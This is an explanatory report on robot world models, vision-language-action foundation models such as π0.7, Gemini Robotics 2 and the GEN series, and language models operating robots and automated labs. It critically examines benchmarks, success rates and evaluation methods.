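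Genie 3, which generated some of SIMA 2's practice worlds, outputs its predictions as video. It runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025). It generates one frame at a time, drawing on up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

| | Dreamer 4 | V-JEPA 2, robot version | Genie 3 |
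|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Game video, keys and mouse movements | Camera images, robot actions and subgoals | A text description, then the user's movements |
| Output | Next latent state, reward and the agent's action | Next latent state | Video frames |
| Duration | One frame at a time, from a limited window of recent frames | Short plans between subgoals | A few minutes |
| Demonstrated use | Training a Minecraft policy | Grasping and moving objects with real arms | Worlds for people to explore and for SIMA 2 to practise in |

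Google then widened access to Genie 3, announcing a prototype for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that Genie 3 cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, which limits its use for preparing a robot for a particular building.

V-JEPA 2 is the most relevant of these systems to the dispute about embodiment. It was trained on over 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, which suggests that a robot can learn much of what it needs to know about moving objects from video. But its tasks were simple, and someone had to supply the subgoals.

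### How errors accumulate

A world model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that a 100-step sequence is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three minutes of Genie 3 video contain 4,320 frames, so each frame would need about a 99.984% chance of being right to give an even chance that they all were.

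This calculation overstates the problem because many errors are harmless, such as a cloud of the wrong shape when a robot is carrying a cup. But it also treats errors as independent, which understates the problem when one error leads to others. If the cup disappears from one frame, the model predicts the next frame from a scene without a cup.

A robot that plans with a world model can limit the effect of prediction errors by taking a new camera image after each action and planning again. Dreamer 4's policy received no new real images while it practised inside its world model, so its developers trained that model with a method designed to keep errors from building up.

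### Testing robots in generated video

Developers also use world models to test finished policies, since physical tests need robots, time and people to reset each scene. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), the policy chooses an action, and a video model generates the result and returns the new image to the policy. A vision-language model then scores the resulting video. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with scores from real robots, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

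Other high correlations come from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the success rates of six policies over the same 90 sessions, with a correlation of 0.983. *OSCAR* (2026) ran a similar test with seven policies and 65 sessions. In both papers, the world model received a recorded sequence of actions and generated video of what followed. The policy never had to react to a generated image, so a mistake in the video couldn't lead it into further mistakes. This kind of test also still requires physical trials to produce the recorded actions.

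Even a perfect correlation would not make the predicted success rates correct. If a world model added 20 percentage points to every policy's score, the correlation would still be 1. Errors in this direction do occur. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line that best fitted their predictions was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

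A policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed about 91% of the time, so the bias is largest for the worst policies. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but the true success rates were measured in a physics simulator, which itself differs from the real world. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used real robots and also found that its world models made tasks look too easy, but it tested only three policies on three tasks, with five real attempts at each combination.

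*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, considers world models useful for ranking robot policies, even though predicted success rates don't always match real ones. But the rankings can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies inside five world models. When the world models generated images in only two computing steps, which saves time, some ranked the Octo policy above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real result. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement between predicted and real results depends on which policies are tested. A new policy may reach situations missing from the world model's training data, or benefit from a flaw in the generated video.

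For now, world models are better suited to choosing which policies to test physically than to replacing physical tests. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a good evaluator should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its ranking and success rate. A world model that shows failed grasps as successful does badly by that standard because it hides the failures a safety test is meant to find.

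## Robot foundation models and the evidence on physical data

The policies that developers test on robots or in generated video increasingly come from *robot foundation models*, large models pretrained on varied data and then used or adapted for many robot tasks. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers train these models on different proportions of web data, recordings of people and recordings of robots, so comparing the models should help to show what physical data contributes. But nearly all the published results come from the companies that built the models.

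### From a camera image to a motor command

Suppose a two-armed robot has to peel a cucumber, one of the tasks that Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7* (2026). Their model, π0.7, comes from the company Physical Intelligence. It turns images into motion as follows:

1. The cameras supply up to four views, including one from each wrist, with up to six frames of recent history from each camera at one-second intervals. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt, such as "peel vegetables", followed by the current step, "pick up the peeler".
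2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 3, processes the images and text.
3. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, reads the larger network's internal activations and generates the robot's next 50 actions.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these actions, then switches to a newer set.
5. A simple controller drives the joints toward each target position, much as in Boston Dynamics' torque formula.

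The 50 actions are an *action chunk*. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second, but the robot follows it for only 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The robot doesn't respond to new observations while following a chunk (open-loop control), but each new chunk takes them into account (closed-loop control). Chunks let a large network control a robot that needs commands faster than the network could produce them one at a time. Each chunk is slightly out of date by the time it is ready, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

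### How flow matching generates an action

Demonstrators often do the same task in different ways. Suppose a cup stands in the robot's path, and the robot passes it on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half. A network trained to output the single action with the smallest average squared error will average the two, go straight ahead and knock the cup over. *Flow matching* avoids this by training the action expert to turn random noise into one of the recorded options.

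Each training example combines a recorded action chunk *A* with random noise *e* of the same size, using a random number *t* between 0 and 1:

x = tA + (1 − t)e

When *t* is 0, *x* is pure noise, and when *t* is 1, it is the recorded action. In between, *x* changes at the constant rate *A* − *e* as *t* rises. The network receives *x*, *t* and the robot's observations, and learns to predict *A* − *e*. On the robot there is no recorded action to mix in, so the action expert starts from fresh noise and moves *x* a short way in the predicted direction, several times over. π0.7 uses five steps. If they are equal, each one is

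new x = old x + 0.2 × predicted (A − e)

For the cup, we can calculate what a perfectly trained network would predict if the noise came from a standard bell curve. Starting from 0.5, *x* moves to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and then 1.00, so the robot passes on the right. Starting from −0.5, *x* ends at −1, so the robot passes on the left. The first prediction points toward the average because pure noise contains no information about which side the demonstrator chose. As *t* rises, *x* contains more of that information, and the predictions increasingly point to one side.

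### Why small errors compound

Flow matching helps a policy choose between good actions, but the policy still has no example to copy after a mistake, such as letting a peeler slip halfway out of the gripper.

Let *ε* be the probability of a mistake at each decision in a familiar situation, and *T* the number of decisions in the task. If the policy always recovers at once, it makes about *εT* bad decisions on average. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every decision after the first mistake is bad too. It then makes about *εT*²/2 bad decisions on average, as long as mistakes are rare. With one mistake per thousand decisions and a task of 100 decisions (50 seconds at two chunks a second), the policy averages 0.1 bad decisions if it recovers and 4.9 if it doesn't. For a task twice as long, the averages are 0.2 and 19.

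One remedy is to have a person take over when the robot's attempt at a task goes wrong, and to train on the recorded correction. These recordings start from situations that the policy's own actions led to, as ordinary demonstrations rarely do. π0.7's training data include such interventions.

Reinforcement learning also uses the attempts that nobody corrected. For its November 2025 model, π*0.6, Physical Intelligence trained a second network to estimate how far the robot was from completing the task. The company labelled an action as good if it brought the robot closer to success than this network predicted. It then trained the policy on both good and bad actions with their labels, and prompted it for good ones when it ran on the robot. The company reported that this more than doubled successes per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

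π0.7 extends the use of labels to all its robot data. Each recorded attempt comes with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a note of where the robot made mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. Ai and colleagues tested the effect by training eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the human demonstrations, with and without labels. With labels, the models kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. Without labels, adding worse data could make a model worse.

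In another comparison, a model trained without any of the robots' own attempts, including those from π*0.6's reinforcement learning, did worse at making espresso, folding boxes and folding laundry than a model trained with them, especially in successes per hour. The removed data also included ordinary test runs, so the comparison shows the value of the robots' own experience in general but doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

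### π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind announced a rival system on 30 July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a VLA that controls a humanoid's whole body, including its legs and five-fingered hands, as well as two-armed robots with grippers. A separate embodied reasoning model plans longer tasks and passes the steps to the VLA. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the developers trained the system specifically on every task in the launch video.

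| | π0.7 | Gemini Robotics 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | VLA with about 5 billion parameters, plus a world model that draws subgoals | VLA plus a planning model, with no sizes given at launch |
| Robot training data | Demonstrations, corrections and the robots' own attempts, including failures | Remote-controlled demonstrations, video examples and simulations |
| Bodies | One- and two-armed robots with grippers, some of them mobile | Two-armed robots and a full humanoid |
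| New bodies | Folded laundry on a type of robot that had no laundry training | A smaller version adapts to new robots, typically with fewer than 200 examples |
| Reported success | Often above 90% on familiar tasks, 60–80% on unfamiliar ones | 32–92% on 11 tasks |

π0.7's 5 billion parameters don't include its world model, which started from a 14-billion-parameter image generator. Every four seconds, or whenever the robot moves on to a new step, the world model can draw what the cameras should see once the step is complete. These pictures were essential when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its robot data contained only the opposite task. The image generator had learned from web data what such a result should look like.

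On familiar tasks, π0.7 roughly matched separate models that Physical Intelligence had trained for each task, and it folded laundry and boxes faster than they did. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only that instruction, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a planning model on the coaching instructions for several such tasks, without having to record any new movements, and the robot did about as well alone as with a live coach.

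Ai and colleagues say they cannot be certain which tasks are unfamiliar to π0.7, because its huge dataset may contain a related skill under another label.

Gemini Robotics 2's results vary much more. Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's figures, most of which also appear in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot | Task and success rate |
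|---|---|
| Humanoid, using its whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf 76.3%, a table 68.4%, the floor 45.7% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a bulb 92%, tie a rubbish bag 44%, seal a ziplock bag 40%, screw in a bulb 36%, use a dustpan 32% |
| Two arms with grippers | Insert parts precisely 89.6%, sort tools into kits 78.9%, pick and place objects 74.2% |

Utomo points out that screwing in a bulb requires keeping it aligned while turning it, whereas unscrewing one allows more error. All five results for the hands are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 attempts at each task. If there were 25, the true success rate for screwing in a bulb could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%.

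These tables do not show that π0.7 is the better model. Its robots all used two-fingered grippers, and none had to balance on two legs. The gripper results, at 74% to 90%, are closer to π0.7's, but each company chose its own tasks and standard of success.

Google DeepMind has since released a successor, which Parada (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's short product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rates. In July, Parada had said the company was still working toward that level of dexterity.

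### Moving a skill to another body

Robots differ in reach, weight and type of hand, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. A general robot model would be much less useful if each new machine needed its own demonstrations of every task.

Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding mainly on small, light robots with two arms, and never on its two-armed UR5e system, which is larger, heavier and harder to control precisely. Its π0.7 model folded shirts on the UR5e without further training, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on the same machine. They did somewhat better on a measure that gives credit for partly finished shirts, scoring 90.9% against the model's 85.6%, and would presumably have improved with practice.

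The robot's movements differed from the recorded ones. Operators of the small robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the UR5e's longer arms. In another task, which required putting a shirt in a bag, the operators had used one of the small robot's arms to hold the bag open. A one-armed UR5e put the shirt in without holding the bag.

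π0.7's training data did include other tasks on the UR5e, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so only the combination of robot and task was new. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports a test on robots that the model had not encountered in pretraining. The model is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. As the developers added hours of data for each task, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, an inexpensive arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot from the company Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%.

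So a pretrained model can adapt to a new robot body with much less data than training one from scratch would take, but it still needs some. Google DeepMind lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the model's weaknesses.

### What the GEN series reports

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both build on models trained on web data. The robotics company Generalist relies far more on recordings of physical work. Its November 2025 paper, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes 270,000 hours (about 31 continuous years) of recordings of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

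GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist connects this with Moravec's paradox, but the experiment compared only robot models and did not measure how large a model needs to be for abstract reasoning.

For the larger models, Generalist reports a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how error falls as data grows:

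L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here *D* is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, *L* is the model's error in predicting the next action on a particular task after further training on that task, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Generalist's text doesn't give a value for *α*, so 0.2 serves here as an illustration. With that value, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63, a 37% reduction. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 37%, and halving the original error takes 32 times the data. At 10,000 new hours a week, the dataset would take more than four and a half years to grow from 270,000 to 2.7 million hours.

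The formula also predicts that the error will eventually fall to almost zero. That can't be right for tasks people do in more than one way, because no amount of data can determine which way the next demonstrator will go around the cup.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with half a million hours of data. Generalist says the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 were trained on data from devices worn by people and used no robot data, although the GEN-0 announcement had mentioned robots among its collection equipment. Adapting GEN-1 to each task then took about an hour of robot data.

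| Task | GEN-0 architecture, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns of results suggest that pretraining on physical recordings helps a lot. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Its improvement over GEN-0 can't be credited to data alone, because GEN-1 also had better training methods, reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model.

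Generalist also reports long runs without a failure, including folding 86 T-shirts and packing more than 1,800 blocks. A policy with a true success rate of 97% would fold 86 shirts in a row about 7% of the time, so the shirt run is weaker evidence of 99% reliability than it looks. The block run is much stronger evidence for its task, unless the company selected its best run. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some uses would need higher reliability than that.

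In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported a different ability, learning a task from one demonstration. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of images, sensor readings and movements in memory. The experimenters put a single demonstration, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, into that memory, and the robot then attempted the task without any change to the network's weights. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small adjustments to the weights, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%.

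Nobody had trained GEN-1.5 to learn from examples in its memory. The demonstration could even come from a simulator, although the model's pretraining contained no simulated data. In some cases, the robot copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence, with connecting movements that neither recording contained.

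It isn't clear how much of this is learning. The ten adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". People often open jars and unzip pouches, so recordings from thousands of homes may well contain similar movements. If so, a single demonstration might do little more than indicate which known skill to use. The announcement would be more informative if it included success rates for the same ten tasks without any demonstration.

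The best evidence that the model does more than recall its training data is a case of improvised tool use. Generalist briefly trained the model on examples of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan instead. The robot lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. A search of about 1.9 million recorded scenes found nothing very similar. But this was a selected example, and the company gives no success rate for it.

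### Prediction error and task success

The scaling law describes prediction error, but robot buyers care whether the robot completes tasks such as folding a box. Generalist found that more pretraining improved both. When its evaluators compared models on real robots without knowing which one was running, those with more pretraining succeeded more often. So prediction error is a useful guide when the same company compares similar models, but there are at least three reasons not to treat it as a substitute for measuring task success.

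Sometimes the worse policy has the lower error. In the cup example, always choosing the middle hits the cup every time, with a squared error of 1. Choosing left or right at random always avoids the cup but matches the demonstrator only half the time. Its error is 0 when it matches and 4 when it doesn't, so its average error is 2, twice that of the policy that hits the cup.

Generalist therefore also measures *reverse KL divergence*, which compares the spread of a model's possible actions with what the demonstrator did. In the cup example, the policy that always hits the cup scores 0.50 and the one that goes round it scores 0.43, so the measure ranks them correctly (lower is better). When Generalist pretrained models on eight different datasets, one model had the highest prediction error on a group of practical tasks but the best reverse KL divergence on the same tasks. The company suggests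 that such models may be good starting points for reinforcement learning, because they retain several ways of doing a task.

Another problem is that developers measure prediction error on recordings of people doing the task. If a policy half-drops the peeler, it may be in a situation the recordings don't include, and its error there could be very large without affecting the published figure. The measure also treats errors of the same size alike. A 2-millimetre error hardly matters when an arm is crossing an empty table, but it can prevent a plug from going into a socket.

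Finally, a robot's success rate doesn't rise in proportion to the fall in its error rate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and failing any one of them ruins it. Cutting the risk of failure at each step from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, but cutting it from 0.01% to 0.005% raises it only from 99.0% to 99.5%. Robots can therefore be useless for a task for a long time and then improve rapidly, even if they follow a smooth scaling law. This may explain some of the jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1.

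### Who has checked these results

By December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published success rates for π0.7, Gemini Robotics 2 or GEN-1.5. Utomo and Humanoid Guide repeat Google DeepMind's figures, so they confirm what the company reported but not how well the robots work.

Outside testing has concentrated on models that anyone can download. In RoboArena, a project that began in 2025, researchers at several universities compare models on their own robots without knowing which model is which. Each researcher chooses the tasks, so developers can't prepare for them. But the project started with older models, including versions of Physical Intelligence's π0, on one standard type of arm, so its results can't be applied to π0.7. Some of its organisers also work on the models being tested.

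Outside testing may become easier. Physical Intelligence has opened a trial service that lets other developers train its latest models on their own data and run them on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 13 October 2026). These developers could publish failures as well as successes.

Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing low scores alongside high ones. Some other companies publish none. Nature Will's (2026) press release for Natura-1, a model with 50 billion parameters and more than a million hours of first-person human data, included no success rates. If the company's figures are right, Natura-1 has about twice GEN-1's data and ten times π0.7's parameters, but that doesn't show that it can do anything those models can't.

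### What physical data adds beyond robot skill

The results so far are about robots doing physical tasks. Judging whether intelligence depends on interaction also requires knowing whose experience the models learned from and whether that experience improved anything besides robot skill.

GEN-1 was pretrained on data from human hands, with roughly 500,000 hours of it for every hour of robot data used for each task. This is evidence against the view that a robot must acquire most of its physical skill through its own body. It doesn't show that watching is enough, because the devices that collected the data recorded movements as well as images, unlike ordinary video. The data also depended on people handling objects, just as Tan and Jaiswal's example depends on someone having eaten bananas.

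The robots' own practice seems to matter most for outperforming the demonstrations. GEN-1 could do some tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated them, and Generalist attributes this partly to learning from experience. Training a policy only to imitate people does little to make it faster than they are. π0.7 also became faster when its training included the robots' own attempts. These results fit Silver and Sutton's argument that imitation limits how capable a system can become. They give the speed claim only limited support, because the practice was in addition to training on a great deal of recorded data.

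There is very little evidence of transfer in the other direction, from physical data to general reasoning. Generalist believes that only experience of the physical world can make "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" finally make sense, but the tests in its announcements cover handling objects, not mathematics, science or reading. The main experiments with π0.7 are also all robot tasks, and some of them show that web data helps the robot, as in the example of the food in the microwave.

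Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, comes closest to a relevant test. It scored 78.5% on ERQA, which asks about physical scenes and what a robot could do in them, compared with 73.0% for the general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to the figures Utomo reproduces. Specialised training evidently helped with these questions, but they cover what ER 2 was trained for. ER 2 also started from a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the scores don't compare the same model before and after training. SIMA 2's science score fell by nearly a fifth after its training in games, which at least shows that learning to act doesn't automatically improve reasoning.

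None of these companies has reported a proper test. That would mean training two copies of the same language model, one on physical recordings and the other on an equal amount of additional text and video, and then comparing them on problems with no physical content.

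## Language models that operate robots and laboratory equipment

π0.7 and GEN-1 learned to move robots from recordings of physical work. Most general language models have had little training of that kind, but they can still operate a robot if other software handles the movement. The model plans, writes code or calls tools, and a separate controller turns each request into motion.

### Choosing skills and writing programs

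SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, had a language model choose from a fixed menu of skills the robot had already learned. As Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains, the model knew that cleaning up a spill starts with getting a rag, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute. But it didn't know what the robot could do from where it stood. SayCan therefore combined two estimates:

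score = usefulness according to the language model × estimated chance that the skill will succeed from here

If the rag is in another room, "pick up the rag" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "go to the kitchen" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot would go to the kitchen first.

In Code as Policies, another early system from Google, the model wrote a Python program that called functions for vision and movement. Such a program can contain a feedback loop, for example "keep moving left until the block is centred". *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the program also remains available after the attempt. An engineer or another model can find the faulty line, fix it and reuse the corrected program.

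### One task, from plan to retry

Li and colleagues describe an imaginary but realistic case in which a coding agent has to put a moka pot on a stove in simulation. Filling in a few details, it goes like this:

1. *Plan.* The model decides to grasp the pot, lift it, carry it to the burner and set it down.
2. *Tool call.* Its program asks a vision function to outline the pot in the camera image, then sends the centre of the outline to a grasping function.
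3. *Execution.* A motion planner works out the joint angles, and the arm's controller drives the joints.
4. *Check.* Images from before and after the grasp show that the fingers closed on air beside the handle.
5. *Retry.* The model changes the target to the handle and runs the program again from fifty starting positions. When most attempts succeed, it saves a note about the fix.

A model that operates a robot has to check whether each action worked, such as whether a pot it lifted reached the burner and stayed upright. Automatic checks like this are often wrong. In FailBench, a test that Li and colleagues cite, the best of 13 vision-language detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If it is 77% accurate on both and a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the detector will miss about 5 of the 20 failures and report about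 18 of the 80 successes as failures. More than half of its failure reports will then be false, and the robot will keep redoing finished work.

Sometimes a model can reliably check whether an action worked only by taking another action. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had language models stack bowls with a real two-armed robot. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models consistently tried lifting the bowl to find out, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and grasped them again.

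### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*). None of them had much experience with robots, and only one team could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote a program to steer the robot, and finally tried to make it find and retrieve the ball by itself, which neither team managed. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

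Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some false claims online, rejected the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured gap between the teams probably understates Claude's advantage on this task. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster than the other team did. However, its program showed only occasional still images, while the other team's had live video.

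Anthropic had also tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the tasks without people, but the model got stuck on the connection. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues reported three trials in which Opus 4.7 worked alone. The table shows its average times.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
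| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Autonomous retrieval of the ball | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. These ratios are very imprecise, because there was only one team of each kind and one of them lost most of a morning to a single mistake. Opus 4.7 was consistent across its three trials, but those trials can't show how long another four people would have taken.

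The comparison also leaves out two kinds of task, because Opus 4.7 couldn't use the handheld controller and Ilie and colleagues didn't time a person using the model's steering program to bring back the ball. A researcher also plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The approvals probably took little effort, but they meant a person could stop a dangerous command and had to agree that a task was finished.

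Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball, but it couldn't control the nudges well enough to bring the ball back. The hardware wasn't the obstacle, because a colleague with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball. The tasks Opus 4.7 finished quickly were largely software work (finding the right library, reading sensor data and writing code). Retrieving the ball needed more physical skill than any of them.

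### How Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs other controllers

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics ER 2 specifically as a planner. According to the company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, so it needs another controller to move anything.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers declare a vision-language-action model (VLA) or a robot's navigation functions as tools that ER 2 can call. To change a light bulb, ER 2 might call the VLA with the instruction "tighten the bulb". While the VLA carries this out, ER 2 monitors the video, plans the next step and decides when to move on or try again. Because ER 2 plans while the robot moves, the robot doesn't have to pause after every step. In one demonstration, ER 2 called the navigation and arm functions of Boston Dynamics' Spot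 to fetch a snack.

The arrangement depends on ER 2 tracking the progress of a task. When Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five equal stages of progress, ER 2 identified the right stage in 57.4% of cases. In a separate test of locating events in video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, its accuracy was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 40 millilitres a second, stopping that late would add about 38 millilitres, which could overfill a small cup. The lower-level controller therefore has to make fast corrections.

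Google DeepMind also tested ER 2 with a person controlling the robot remotely in place of the VLA, which helps show whether a failure comes from bad planning or clumsy movement. ER 2 did better than its predecessor whether it was paired with the human operator, a real VLA or a simulated one.

A second robot can be treated as another set of tools. Hansen and Xu describe a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, and a two-armed Franka robot working together, with one handing over to the other partway through a job. The planner must assign each step to a robot that can do it, and it mustn't start the second robot until the first has finished. Mistakes about progress therefore matter more than with one robot, but Hansen and Xu report no success rate for such handovers. According to the model card, users should not rely on ER 2 in health care, transport or other work where a malfunction could foreseeably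 injure someone.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of manipulation by using a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. A language model could make it drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send a message. The robot had to deliver butter in a home or office. Sharrock and colleagues split this job into five subtasks before testing the whole delivery. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools.

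| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Find packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Identify butter bag | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice person has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait for pickup | 67% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
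| Plan long route | 100% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

When the person had left the marked spot, no model noticed and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. This counted as a failure, although looking again before answering is often sensible. Even Opus 4.1's 60% score on long routes may be due more to luck than planning, because the models kept choosing points on the other side of walls and the robot sometimes drifted around the corner after repeated failures.

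Sharrock and colleagues conclude that training for embodied reasoning didn't help, because Gemini ER 1.5 scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is weak, since ER 1.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts and 2.5 Pro in 12 of 30, and ER 1.5 may derive from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of newer models, run in simulation. Each agent can control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. On the 456 core tasks, where agents had only the robot's sensors and usually one attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 33.6% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 25.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 24.1%. The core set excludes tasks that were easy or that a smaller GPT-6 model had already solved, so scores on the full exam would be higher.

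Wang and colleagues also gave the agents the exact state of the simulator and unlimited resets. On the 391 tasks that they ran both with and without this help, it raised Astra's success rate from 30% to 77%. The resets helped more than knowing exactly where everything was. Much of Astra's success as a robot programmer therefore depends on being able to fail repeatedly and start again, which isn't possible in a room full of breakable objects. Astra also did worse under time pressure. On 54 tasks with moving objects or opponents, it solved 23 when the simulator paused while it reasoned and 17 when the simulator kept running.

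### Choosing experiments for an automated laboratory

A language model can work more easily in an automated laboratory than in a kitchen because the machines repeat a few standard movements, most experiments can wait while the model generates a response, and an instrument measures the result. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan well-known chemical reactions and write the code for laboratory robots to carry them out.

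In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment with GPT-5. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. The cost and the yield depend on a mixture of many ingredients that affect one another. Each round worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures.
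2. Software checked that the laboratory could physically make them.
3. Robots prepared the mixtures, and instruments measured how much protein each one produced.
4. GPT-5 analysed the measurements and used them to choose the next batch.

Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best one cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with the previous published record. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures, and the result covers only one protein.

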